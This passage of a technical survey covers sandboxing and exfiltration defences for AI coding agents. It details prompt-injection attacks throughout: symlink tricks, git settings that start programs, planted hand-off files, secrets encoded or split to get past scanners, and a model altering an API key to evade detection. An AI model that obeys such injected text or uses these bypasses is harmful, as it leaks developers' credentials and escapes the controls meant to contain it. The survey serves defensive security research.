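A container or virtual machine can also hold the whole agent. A virtual machine separates the agent from the host more strongly than a container does because it has its own kernel. Developers can run the command sandbox inside either one, so commands get less access than the harness. But in an unprivileged container, bubblewrap needs a weaker mode that lets commands see more information about other processes.

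Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option makes it act without asking first. Anthropic says to use it only with the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the runtime, and that the command sandbox alone isn't enough for a fully unattended run. Claude Code can enforce its built-in command sandbox across an organisation, but administrators need other software to make developers run the agent inside an outer container.

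### Flaws that acted before the user trusted the project

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Two flaws allowed a project to act before the developer answered. Rashidi checked both against the US National Vulnerability Database:

- **CVE-2025-59536:** Claude Code could run code from the project before the developer accepted the trust prompt. The developer only had to start Claude Code in that project's directory. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.
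- **CVE-2026-21852:** This is the flaw described earlier that exposed Anthropic API keys while Claude Code loaded a project. It has a severity score of 7.5, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

Sandboxing the whole Claude Code process, rather than only its shell commands, could have reduced the damage in both cases by limiting which files the project's code could open and which servers could receive a stolen key.

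Declining to trust a project doesn't make it safe to work on. Zhu and colleagues planted attacks in project instructions, a tool's description and external code that the agent would download. Each product faced 60 checks:

| Product | Attacks that succeeded in a trusted project | Attacks that succeeded in an untrusted project |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 54 | 30 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 30 |
| GitHub Copilot | 40 | 30 |
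| Gemini CLI | 44 | 0, because it refused to start |

Marking a project as untrusted can stop the harness from loading the project's settings and instructions. But the agent still has to read the project's files to do its work, and attackers can plant instructions in those files too.

### A test of 66 attack commands

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a working sandbox on one Windows 11 computer. Jing doesn't name the product, but it was probably Codex's Windows sandbox, which uses restricted tokens, because its `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access` modes have the same names as Codex's.

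The sandbox was the last layer of a system that checks an agent's actions against a written policy. Jing ran 94 commands that the policy should have blocked. Each disguised a forbidden action, for example by writing a path in an unusual form or using another programming language's file functions.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The tool or shell reported a denial | 57 |
| The sandbox needed approval and nobody could give it | 4 |
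| The command took effect | 5 |
| The agent itself refused | 5 |
| The command couldn't run in the test set-up | 10 |
| The command ran but had no effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |

Jing counts only the 66 commands in the first three rows as tests of the sandbox, and five of them (7.6%) took effect. Three of those five deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows changes. The result for a fourth was unreliable because the agent had created some of the files involved.

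The fifth command was a true escape. It deleted a decoy file on a different volume from the workspace (a volume is a separate storage area, such as a drive), and Windows reported success. The sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every volume, but it blocked deletions only on the volume that held the workspace. Although this was the only escape in 66, an attacker who knew about the gap could probably use it repeatedly on any similar computer with a second volume.

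Jing also ran the commands with the sandbox off. In 88 valid comparisons, 45 commands that the sandbox had refused ran without it, and none changed in the other direction. This is good evidence that the sandbox blocked many attacks that would otherwise have worked. But it isn't much evidence about credential theft, because the sandbox didn't refuse commands that only read files.

The test also shows why a sandbox needs real trials. Before running the commands, Jing modelled the sandbox and predicted that 7.7% of the wider set of attacks would succeed, almost the same as the measured 7.6%. But none of the five commands Jing predicted would succeed were among the five that took effect. Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it.

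When Jing asked the agent to do something the sandbox denied, the agent requested wider access unprompted. The request failed because nobody was there to approve it. Had a developer been present, the outcome would have depended on their answer, which the study didn't test.

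## Links, repository settings and planted files that defeat path rules

A path rule such as "commands may not read `.env`" identifies a file by its name. If the set-up script can reach the file under another name, the rule may not apply, even though the sandbox enforces it. Commey traces many published attacks on coding agents to this fault, in which a check approves a name and a later step acts on a different object. The name can be a path, a command or the text of an approval prompt, and the object is the file that the kernel opens or the program that runs.

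In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found flaws in the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a similar fault. The harness classifies a command or domain as safe early on, and later steps rely on that classification without checking whether it still holds. Meged recommends checking again at the point of use.

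### Other names for the same file

A symbolic link is a small file that holds the path of another file. A program that opens the link normally gets the other file. Git repositories can contain such links, and Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes an attack that used them and worked on six coding agents: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity. The attack repository contains a link that looks like a project settings file but leads to a sensitive file in the home directory, such as the list of SSH keys accepted for logging in to the machine. The README contains an instruction to edit the settings file, and an agent that follows it changes the sensitive file instead.

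Seatbelt would catch this in a sandboxed command, but the harness's own file tools have to resolve the link themselves.

The approval prompts gave little protection because they showed the link's name instead of its target. In Claude Code, the real target appeared in the model's reasoning, but the prompt showed only `project_settings.json`. Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote the file before offering to undo the change, and Augment never asked for approval.

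Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Anthropic first rejected the report because the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit, but a user who sees the wrong file name can't agree to the real change. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report, although Wiz's table lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code.

Cursor tried to resolve links before writing, but when it couldn't resolve a path, it used the original one and wrote without approval, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A link to a file that didn't exist yet was enough to cause this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) describes a related flaw in Cursor's sandbox, which let each command write to its working directory and let the agent choose that directory. The agent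 could therefore overwrite the helper program that applies the sandbox, so that later commands ran without one. Cursor 3.0 fixed both flaws.

Hard links are more difficult to handle. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, so there is no target path to follow and neither name is the original. A program can detect that a file has more than one name, but a rule about `.env` won't match the others.

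Changing the letter case of a path can also get it past a rule. On a Mac's default file system, `.ENV` opens `.env`. A check can look up the stored spelling of an existing file, but a new file has no stored spelling yet. If an agent creates `.VSCODE/tasks.json`, a case-sensitive rule for `.vscode` doesn't match it, and the editor later loads it as its own task file.

Git keeps a copy of every committed file in its own database. *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a sandbox that hid a file in the workspace but let git print the committed version without approval. The report is one user's account, but the same could happen in any sandbox that hides a tracked file and leaves git's database readable.

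### A directory swapped after the check

Resolving a path before the check isn't enough if another process can change the path afterwards. Suppose a helper program outside the sandbox opens files for the agent. It checks that `data/report.txt` is in the workspace and then opens that path. Between those two steps, a background process replaces the `data` directory with a link to the home directory. The helper then opens a file it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

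ZTAC, the macOS prototype from *Names Are Not Objects*, has such a helper and two defences against the swap. ZTAC opens a path one directory at a time, refusing any link on the way, and it prevents commands from leaving background processes behind. Commey ran ten trials with each combination of the defences on or off. The swap succeeded in all ten trials with both off and in none with at least one on.

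### Git settings that start programs

Git can start programs named in a repository's `config` file. For example, the `core.fsmonitor` setting names a helper that reports which files have changed, and git may start it when `git status` runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45033* (2026) counts more than 15 similar settings. A harness that allows `git status` as a read-only command may therefore let git run whatever program the repository names.

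Cloning a repository doesn't copy its `config` file, so an attacker has to deliver the settings some other way. They can do this by placing a bare repository, a directory of git's own data without working files, inside an ordinary project. If a git command runs inside the bare repository, git uses its settings. OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026) records this flaw in Copilot CLI, which GitHub fixed in version 1.0.43.

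An attacker can also send the whole project as a folder. On 1 September 2026 Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The flaws require the project to arrive with its `.git` directory already inside, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive, as the firm explains in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. Four of the eight had no patch when the research came out, according to the security vendor grith.

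grith tested two remedies on one version of git. A protection from 2022 against bare repositories didn't stop a hostile setting in an ordinary `.git` directory, but switching off `core.fsmonitor` for the command did. That leaves the other settings on INCIBE's count. A harness can't switch off all of them in advance, because repositories can choose the names of some, such as filters that process files when git stages them. In Commey's tests, only a sandbox around git stopped a hostile filter.

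Command options can also make a normally harmless git command dangerous. Codex ran `git show` without approval because it usually only displays changes. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that Codex checked the command's name but not its options. One option let the command overwrite the repository's settings, so that the developer's next `git diff` would run a program named in those settings. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0.

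### Files that other tools run later

The overwritten git settings are an example of a hand-off file, a file written inside the workspace that a tool outside the sandbox later runs or acts on. A sandbox that enforces every rule correctly can still fail to prevent this, because the agent needs to write files in the workspace and the developer's tools trust those files.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors such hand-offs. Of the seven findings in their series, five depended on a planted file:

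| Planted file | What runs or follows it | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task file in `.vscode` | The editor | Antigravity |
| Hook in `.claude` settings | Cursor's hook system | Cursor |
| Interpreter in a Python virtual environment (a folder with a project's own copy of Python) | The editor's Python extension, when it looks for interpreters | Cursor |
| Git settings in a directory not named `.git` | The editor's git extension, when it scans for repositories | Cursor |
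| The repository's own `.git/config` | The next `git diff` | Codex |

The other two used a gap in Antigravity's sandbox profile and the socket of Docker's background service. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in the table. Google rated the Antigravity findings lower because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository with planted instructions. Developers who work on other people's code regularly trust outside repositories, so this condition gives them little protection. According to Techzine, another firm, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier in 2026.

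Cohen (2026) explains the fourth case in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*. Cursor's Seatbelt profile denied writes to any path ending in `.git/config`, but git can keep a repository's data in a directory with any name if a small file called `.git` points to it. A sandboxed agent could create such a repository and set `core.fsmonitor` in it to run a planted program. Cursor's git extension then detected the new repository and ran git, which started the program. Cohen's program opened the Calculator. Opening the Calculator had failed inside the sandbox in earlier tests, so its success is good evidence that the program ran outside.

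Cohen recommends that the sandbox protect whatever directory the `.git` file points to. The editor should also switch off `core.fsmonitor` while it looks for repositories, and ask the user before it trusts a new one.

### How ZTAC resolves a name before deciding

ZTAC, short for Zero-Trust Agent Cells, puts a program called a broker between the agent and everything it acts on. Suppose a repository contains `config.txt`, a symbolic link to `.env`, and an injected instruction tells the agent to read it. Commey's design handles the request as follows:

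1. Before the session, a launcher starts the whole agent process in a Seatbelt sandbox. The agent can load its own code, read its signing key and connect to one Unix socket, where the broker listens. It can't read the workspace, use the network or start programs.
2. The agent sends a signed request to read `config.txt`. The broker checks the signature and refuses requests that are out of date or that it has seen before. It needs the signature because any program the user runs can connect to the socket.
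3. The broker follows the link and finds `.env`. It records the file's inode, a number that identifies the file whatever its name, and checks whether the file has other hard links.
4. The broker applies the policy to `.env`, ignoring letter case. The policy requires approval for this file, and also for reading any file with more than one hard link.
5. A reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, with the agent's stated reason, and approves or denies it.
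6. If the reviewer approves, the agent repeats the request. The broker resolves the path again, opens the file one directory at a time, and compares its inode with the approved one.
7. The broker writes a signed log entry before it acts and another afterwards.

Each approval works once, for one agent, and lapses if the request no longer leads to the same file. An approval for a git commit is also tied to the current commit, the branch and the staged changes, so the agent can't add a file after the review.

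The agent can also ask the broker to run a program, which then opens files directly, so the broker compiles its path rules into a Seatbelt profile for each program it starts. A running program can't request approval, so the profile denies whatever the broker would have sent to the reviewer. Seatbelt matches names and wouldn't recognise a protected file opened through a hard link, so the broker refuses to start any program while a file in the workspace has more than one hard link. This also blocks some harmless projects, because git can create hard links when it clones from a local directory.

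The broker fixes which repository a git command uses and sets 14 risky settings to safe values. It also rejects options that write files, start programs or select another repository, even when they are abbreviated.

ZTAC's default policy has 26 path rules, and several cover hand-off files. Where a tool recognises a directory by its contents, the rule names the file the tool looks for. Git doesn't accept a directory as a repository unless it contains a file called `HEAD`, so a rule about `HEAD` works whatever the directory is called. Cursor's rule about `.git/config` worked only if the directory was called `.git`.

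Commey acknowledges that someone still has to list these files for every tool. No list can cover all of them, because an agent that is allowed to edit a test or build file can plant code there. The developer will run that code at the next build unless a review of the change catches it.

### CompGuard's use of openat2

CompGuard, the Linux defence that Shah and Kathrotia published in November 2026, controls links with `openat2`, a system call that lets the caller set conditions for the kernel to check while it follows a path. For access to the workspace, CompGuard has the kernel refuse any path that leads outside. Virtual environments need links between files in the workspace, and those still work. CompGuard's supervisor process refuses all links when it inspects settings files.

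The kernel resolves and opens the path in a single call, which leaves no gap for the directory swap. macOS, where ZTAC runs, doesn't have this call, so ZTAC's broker has to check each directory itself. But restricting paths to the workspace doesn't protect secrets stored inside it. A symbolic or hard link from `config.txt` to `.env` satisfies CompGuard's first condition.

CompGuard instead tries to track secret data after a tool has read it. It gives each tool permissions for one call only and records which files and settings contain confidential values. It also makes `.git/hooks` and `.git/config` read-only. Those rules cover only fixed paths, as did the Cursor rule that Cohen got past. Shah and Kathrotia don't describe a rule for git data stored elsewhere.

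The CompGuard paper's main test had 280 tasks in which an agent combined harmless tools into an attack. For example, one tool checked a settings file and saved a report, and another posted the report to a server. The attacks succeeded in 79.6% of tasks without a defence and in an average of 0.8% with CompGuard. In a group of attacks that planted git hooks and similar files, one of 32 completed trials changed `.envrc`, a shell settings file in the workspace, before CompGuard reversed the change. The paper counts such a trial as blocked when it claims a 100% block rate, so the 0.8% figure is more informative.

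Shah and Kathrotia also tried a filter on the text of tool calls. Of 30 attacks that injected shell commands, 19 succeeded with the filter and 17 without it. The difference is too small to show that the filter made matters worse, but it clearly didn't help, because the model rewrote blocked commands. With CompGuard, agents completed 98 of 100 harmless tasks, up from 91 without it, mainly because fewer runs timed out.

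### ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks

Commey ran 74 attacks against ZTAC and three simpler designs. The first design let the agent use its tools without restriction. The second used an allowlist of relative paths, certain programs and git subcommands, and approved hosts. The third added a command sandbox modelled on those in deployed agents. Programs in the sandbox could read everything but write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and they had no network access.

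The tests checked whether each attack had its intended effect, for example whether a marked secret reached a server or a file outside the workspace changed. The table gives the number of successful attacks, with those that ZTAC held for a reviewer in brackets:

| Type of attack | Attacks | Direct access | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held) |
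| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) |
| Hand-off files | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent process acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14 held) |

Both attacks that got past ZTAC sent a disguised secret to a server that the policy allowed. A reviewer could still let an attack through by approving one of the 14 held requests.

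The gap between the last two columns overstates what ZTAC would add to a real product. The simpler designs have no signed requests or approvals, so they could not have stopped the 11 attacks on those features. Deployed agents do ask for approval, and some of those prompts might have stopped other attacks.

The result for hand-off files is stronger, though the test ran only three of the eight. For those three, it ran git or the planted interpreter outside the sandbox, as a developer would. The other five involved editor tasks and agent hooks, which need an interactive editor, so the test checked only that the planted file was in place.

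Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced the mechanisms of published incidents. The allowlist alone stopped none of them:

| Incident | Agents affected | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous options on read-only commands | Claude Code | Stopped | Blocked |
| `git show` overwriting git settings | Codex | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Nested bare repository | Copilot CLI | Stopped | Held for review |
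| GitSpawn | Seven agents | Stopped | Blocked |
| Git data in a directory with another name | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Replaced Python interpreter | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Editor task | Antigravity | Succeeded | Held for review |
| Hook in agent settings | Cursor | Succeeded | Held for review |
| Socket of a privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Stopped | Blocked |
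| GhostApproval | Six agents | Succeeded | Blocked |

Commey didn't run the affected products, so the table shows how well each design handles the mechanism, not how a current release would perform. The command sandbox stopped GitSpawn because git ran inside it. A command sandbox may not cover git calls that an agent makes in the background to gather context, which are the calls Manifold's advice to vendors concerns.

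### Which defences mattered

Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one or two at a time. Removing the approval requirement let 18 more attacks succeed, more than any other change to the broker or its rules. Much of ZTAC's result therefore depends on a careful reviewer, and the study had no human reviewers. Without the sandbox around the agent process, all ten attacks that avoided the broker succeeded. The agent could read the SSH key directly, approve its own request and erase the log.

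When the broker checked the requested name instead of the file it resolved to, five more attacks succeeded. When approvals covered only the text of a request, two more attacks succeeded. Some defences overlap, so testing each one alone can understate its value. Removing only the extra checks on git let one more attack through, and removing only the sandbox around programs let two more through, but removing both let five more through.

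While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed:

| What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|
| After a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, the agent pointed the link at `.env` | Tie the approval to the resolved file |
| After a reviewer approved a commit, the agent staged a backdoor for the same commit | Tie the approval to the staged changes |
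| A background process swapped a directory between the check and the read | Open paths one directory at a time |
| A script wrote a workflow file in an ordinary folder, then renamed the folder `.github` | Prevent programs from renaming a folder to or from a protected name |
| The agent created an editor task under `.VSCODE` | Ignore letter case in the rules |
| A setting meant to disable outside diff programs broke ordinary diffs | Use git's own option for this |
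| Text in a file's name became part of a Seatbelt profile and widened access | Treat file names as plain data in the profile |
| A program read `.env` through an existing hard link | Refuse to start programs while such links exist |

All except the broken diff are the kind of fault that ZTAC is meant to prevent. Commey fixed all eight before the final test, but reports that adding attacks kept revealing new aliases. Commey, the sole author, wrote both the system and the attacks, so an outside team might well find more.

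### What ZTAC blocks and how much time it adds

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations on a small Python project, while the three simpler designs completed all 46. ZTAC failed to start a second program from Python, create a virtual environment, or read environment settings through Python. It needed eight approvals, which a simulated reviewer always gave.

ZTAC did worse on longer jobs, completing four of seven workflows, such as adding a feature, testing it and committing the result. It failed to set up a virtual environment, to run a build that starts other programs, and to commit edited files without staging them first. Developers could easily avoid the last failure by staging the files. Commey says ZTAC could safely let builds start other programs only if those programs were all guaranteed to end with the request, which Linux can ensure through its control groups.

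Speed is a smaller problem. A request that does nothing takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds through ZTAC's broker, mostly because the broker saves each request's identifier to disk so that nobody can replay it after a restart. A short Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds with the broker and 8.0 without it. A developer would hardly notice these delays, since Shah and Kathrotia put one turn of a language model at 1.5 to 3.5 seconds. They also give CompGuard's overhead as about 0.06 milliseconds per call, excluding some 1.8 milliseconds to start a new process. Several agents that share one ZTAC broker could wait much longer, because it handles one request at a time and a slow test run would hold up the rest.

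Commey scripted both the attacks and the harmless work, and didn't run an existing coding agent in ZTAC. Running one would mean replacing its tools with calls to the broker. The scripts also stopped a workflow at its first failure, whereas a model might find another way to finish the job or keep asking the reviewer for access.

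## Secrets sent to an approved destination

Suppose the set-up script uploads the workspace's `.env` file to a GitHub repository, using an access token it carries for the attacker's own account. The sandbox lets the script read the workspace and connect to the proxy, and the proxy opens a tunnel to `api.github.com` because the developer has put it on the list of allowed destinations. The attacker later downloads the file from the repository.

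In an approved-destination leak, a secret goes to a server that the policy allows. This can happen even when the sandbox and the proxy enforce their rules correctly, because a hostname rule controls only where a request goes, not what it contains. Commey lists such leaks among the attacks that ZTAC isn't meant to stop.

### Five configurations compared

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured these leaks with an agent that did small jobs in a repository, such as updating a document or uploading a report. In the attack tasks, a README, a guide, a script or a tool's output contained injected instructions. A `.env` file held a fake token that changed with every run, and the policy deliberately let the agent read it. Two local web servers stood in for outside services, one approved and one forbidden.

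The study combined three controls. A guard checked each tool call that the model proposed against rules on file paths, servers and shell commands. A sandbox ran the agent's commands in a container with no network and made certain workflow files read-only. A program on the host could send requests that the guard had approved. In its basic form, this program worked like an egress proxy with a hostname rule, because it didn't check the contents of requests.

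A run counted as harmful if the token reached either server, the agent contacted the forbidden server, or a protected file changed. Singh and Srinivasa checked for these outcomes in the servers' records and the saved files, because a leak to the approved server would look like an ordinary permitted request in the controls' own logs.

The smaller cohort had seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, and the larger had 18 and 12. The agent did each task twice in every configuration:

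| Configuration | Harm, 110-run cohort | Harmless tasks completed | Harm, 300-run cohort | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard only | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox only | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and host delivery | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same, with matching of secret lines | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

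In the larger cohort, the sandbox alone prevented all harm, but all 12 harmless runs that needed the network failed. With host delivery, all 12 succeeded, but the host program also sent the secret in four attacked runs. With the guard alone, four runs leaked the secret and two changed protected files. Adding the sandbox stopped the file changes but not the four leaks, because the host program sent whatever the guard had approved.

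Line matching records every non-comment line of at least eight characters in `.env` at the start of a run, and the host program then refuses any request that contains one of those lines. This stopped both leaks in the smaller cohort. In one task of the larger cohort, however, an injected instruction asked for an "environment fingerprint" to go with a release, and the model sent the token's value without the variable name. The request contained no complete line from the file, so the host program delivered it. The instruction hadn't told the model to leave out the name, so the check failed without a deliberate attempt to evade it. Both remaining leaks came from repeats of this task.

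A leak also did not stop the agent from finishing its job. In the smaller cohort, it completed the legitimate task in all 70 attacked runs, including the 11 harmful ones, so a developer who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. In the larger cohort, it completed 29 of 36 legitimate tasks without controls and 23 of 36 with all the controls on. That drop is a poor measure of how much the controls hindered legitimate work, because more than half of the failures across the five configurations were on tasks that counted as complete only if a protected file changed. In most of the other failures, the agent reached a limit of ten model responses.

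These counts come from a small test. Every run used the same local model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, and two repeats of a task are not independent trials. Even without controls, most attacked runs in the larger cohort caused no harm, so some of the zeros come from attacks that never worked on this model. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that a result of 0/36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on these tasks. An earlier 300-run version gave the same harm counts, except that line matching missed one leak instead of two. The study is good evidence that host delivery can reopen the leak, but not good evidence of how often this happens in practice.

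### The SafeAgents and OpenShell follow-up

The guard and sandbox in those cohorts used simple rules written for the study, so Singh and Srinivasa also tested two existing tools. SafeAgents sits between the agent and its model and removes forbidden tool calls from the model's replies. OpenShell restricts the files and network connections that the agent's tools can use. In a first test of 24 runs, SafeAgents had its scanner off and applied only its default rules for servers and tools. It let the secret through in both runs of an approved-destination attack. OpenShell's strict policy blocked both leaks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads.

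A larger follow-up of 80 runs turned the scanner on. It applies 131 checks to each proposed call, blocks calls with serious findings, and may pass lesser findings to a judge, which was the same local model that drove the agent. If the judge fails to give a usable answer, SafeAgents blocks the call. There were six attack tasks and two harmless ones, each done twice:

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs | Valid attack runs, of 12 | Harmless tasks completed |
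|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 10 | 12 | 4/4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 | 8 | 4/4 |
| OpenShell | 0 | 12 | 2/4 |
| Both, without host delivery | 0 | 9 | 2/4 |
| Both, with host delivery | 2 | 7 | 4/4 |

Twelve runs are invalid because the judge gave no readable verdict. Singh and Srinivasa left them out of the harm counts, since a block caused by an error isn't evidence of good judgement. If all 12 had been harmful, the totals would have been 8 of 12 for SafeAgents alone, 3 of 12 for both tools without host delivery, and 7 of 12 with it. The verdicts were probably missing because the judge's output was limited to 256 tokens. When they replayed all 18 of the judge's inputs at that limit, the same 12 failed because the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge decided to block in all 18 cases.

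A higher limit would not have stopped the two leaks under host delivery. In both, the agent sent the whole `.env` file in base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text, and the request never reached the judge. The host program was part of the study's test software, not SafeAgents or OpenShell, so these leaks don't indicate a flaw in either product. They do show that a more elaborate guard can miss the same kind of leak as a simple one.

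OpenShell stopped attacks that SafeAgents missed. For example, one attack wrote to a protected file under another name, which worked with SafeAgents alone but failed under OpenShell's strict policy. In the valid runs, OpenShell alone prevented all harm, so adding SafeAgents prevented no more.

### What content scanning can catch

Content scanners search outgoing requests for secrets, as Aegis OS's proxy does, and mainly use two methods:

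| Method | What the scanner looks for | What it misses even without disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Token patterns | Text in a recognisable format, such as a cloud provider's keys or the first line of a private key | Secrets with no fixed format, such as most passwords |
| Known secrets | Exact values that someone has registered | Secrets that nobody has registered |

A scanner's effectiveness also depends on which parts of a request it checks. ZTAC applies token patterns to a request's body, its decoded URL and all its headers. When Commey turned off full-request scanning, two more attacks succeeded, one with a key in the URL and the other with a key in a header.

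One of the two attacks that got past ZTAC encoded an access key in base64, and the other sent each half of the key in a separate request. Both methods also get past a search for known secrets, because no single request contains the exact key. Commey concludes that pattern scanning catches only careless or word-for-word leaks.

Adding the encoded form of each secret to the search list can still miss leaks, because base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the same token produces different text depending on where it falls in the file. In a separate 72-run study, Singh and Srinivasa used a leak detector that searched for exact base64 copies of the token and of the original `.env` file. It missed three leaks, which they later found by decoding the requests. The correction raised the count of harmful runs with the guard alone from two of six to four of six.

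A scanner could decode any base64, but a script can also compress the secret, encrypt it or use a custom encoding, and no scanner can try every possibility. To catch a secret split across requests, the scanner would have to store earlier requests and search them for fragments. Short fragments also appear in harmless text, so matching on them would block legitimate requests too.

An attacker needs no special skill to disguise a secret, because the model can do it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and post them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A hostname rule could have blocked that server, but if the server had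 been an approved one, a pattern scan would have had only encoded text to search.

Scanning what the agent reads, instead of what it sends, did not help in Singh and Srinivasa's tests. PromptGuard 2, a small model trained to recognise injected instructions, flagged none of 19 sets of attack files, although it flagged all three blatant injections included as a check. The attack files read like ordinary project documentation, but the tests don't show whether that is why the model missed them.

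A scanner is still worth having against accidents, such as an agent that copies a working key into a bug report.

### Services that store what they receive

A secret sent to an approved destination is useful to an attacker only if they can collect it. Services that store data for many customers make this easy. On a code host, the attacker can read a secret left in a file in their own repository or in a comment on a public issue. Companies that provide AI models often store files too, and a coding agent can't work without access to its model.

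Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that data can be stolen through an approved destination using Anthropic's Files API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, from 2025, injected text made Claude save a user's data to a file and upload it to the attacker's account. Anthropic first treated the report as a model safety issue, outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. It accepted the finding as a security issue on 30 October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. The article also reports that later versions of Claude began to treat obvious API keys as suspicious, and that Rehberger got past this by disguising the code.

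Anthropic's next product, Claude Cowork, had the same weakness. It is an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine and can reach only approved domains, including `api.anthropic.com`. Two days after its release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated uploads to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic describes one such attack, reported by an outside party. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was an approved domain.

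Anthropic now describes each entry in its allowlist as a "capability grant", because approving a domain makes every function on that domain available. For `api.anthropic.com`, this included uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

In November 2026 the security company Darktrace used Anthropic's storage to send commands to Claude Code as well as to receive stolen files. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test, which assumed the attacker had already broken into a developer's computer and taken their Claude credentials. Darktrace created a shared set of text files in the victim's own Claude workspace. Claude Code repeatedly checked one file for new jobs and wrote its results to another. Claude Code carried out nine jobs on a simulated company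 network, then uploaded a 1 GB file in three pieces. All the instructions and results travelled through `api.anthropic.com`, which Claude Code contacts in normal use.

In the test, the stolen data went into the victim's own account, where the attacker could collect it with the stolen key. The test didn't exploit a flaw in Anthropic's platform or involve breaking out of a sandbox. Darktrace hasn't seen the method in real attacks or reproduced it on other platforms, but it notes that OpenAI has a similar function for uploading files.

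### Secrets in the agent's published output

Many projects run a coding agent automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request. The agent works on a temporary machine that may hold access tokens and the key for its model, and the workflow may post the agent's answer on the project's public page. If the answer contains a secret, an attacker can read it there, without involving any server other than the code host that the workflow has to use.

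Meged, the Novee Security researcher, tested such workflows on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using default configurations. Help Net Security describes a sequence in which a bot takes shell commands from a pull request's description, gets them approved, and posts their output in the discussion. Approving a read-only command and posting a command's output may each be reasonable, but together they can publish a secret. Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets in these tests.

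Anthropic fixed each problem Meged reported, and he used each fix to decide where to look next. In the last round, he says, he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing data or leaving a log entry. The harness in Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Meged advises teams to trace where each piece of an agent's output goes and to check whether a later step publishes it or uses it with wider permissions.

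Microsoft (2026) found a related gap in Anthropic's workflow for GitHub. The harness's file-reading tool, which runs outside the command sandbox, could open a system file that lists the harness's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, injected text described the task as a compliance review and got the model to alter the key slightly before printing it. GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known key formats, didn't detect the altered key.

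Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could then have read the key in a public comment or in the job's log. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it, by blocking the tool from reading several such files. The fix removes one source of secrets but doesn't change what the workflow publishes, so any other secret the agent can read could still leak the same way.

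### Fixed message formats

If an agent needs to send only a few kinds of message, the proxy can refuse everything else. Singh and Srinivasa call such a rule a publication contract and tested it on one pair of tasks. In both tasks, the agent had to inspect `.env` and then publish a short status report with an encoded attachment. The attachment was a public file in the harmless task and `.env` itself in the attack.

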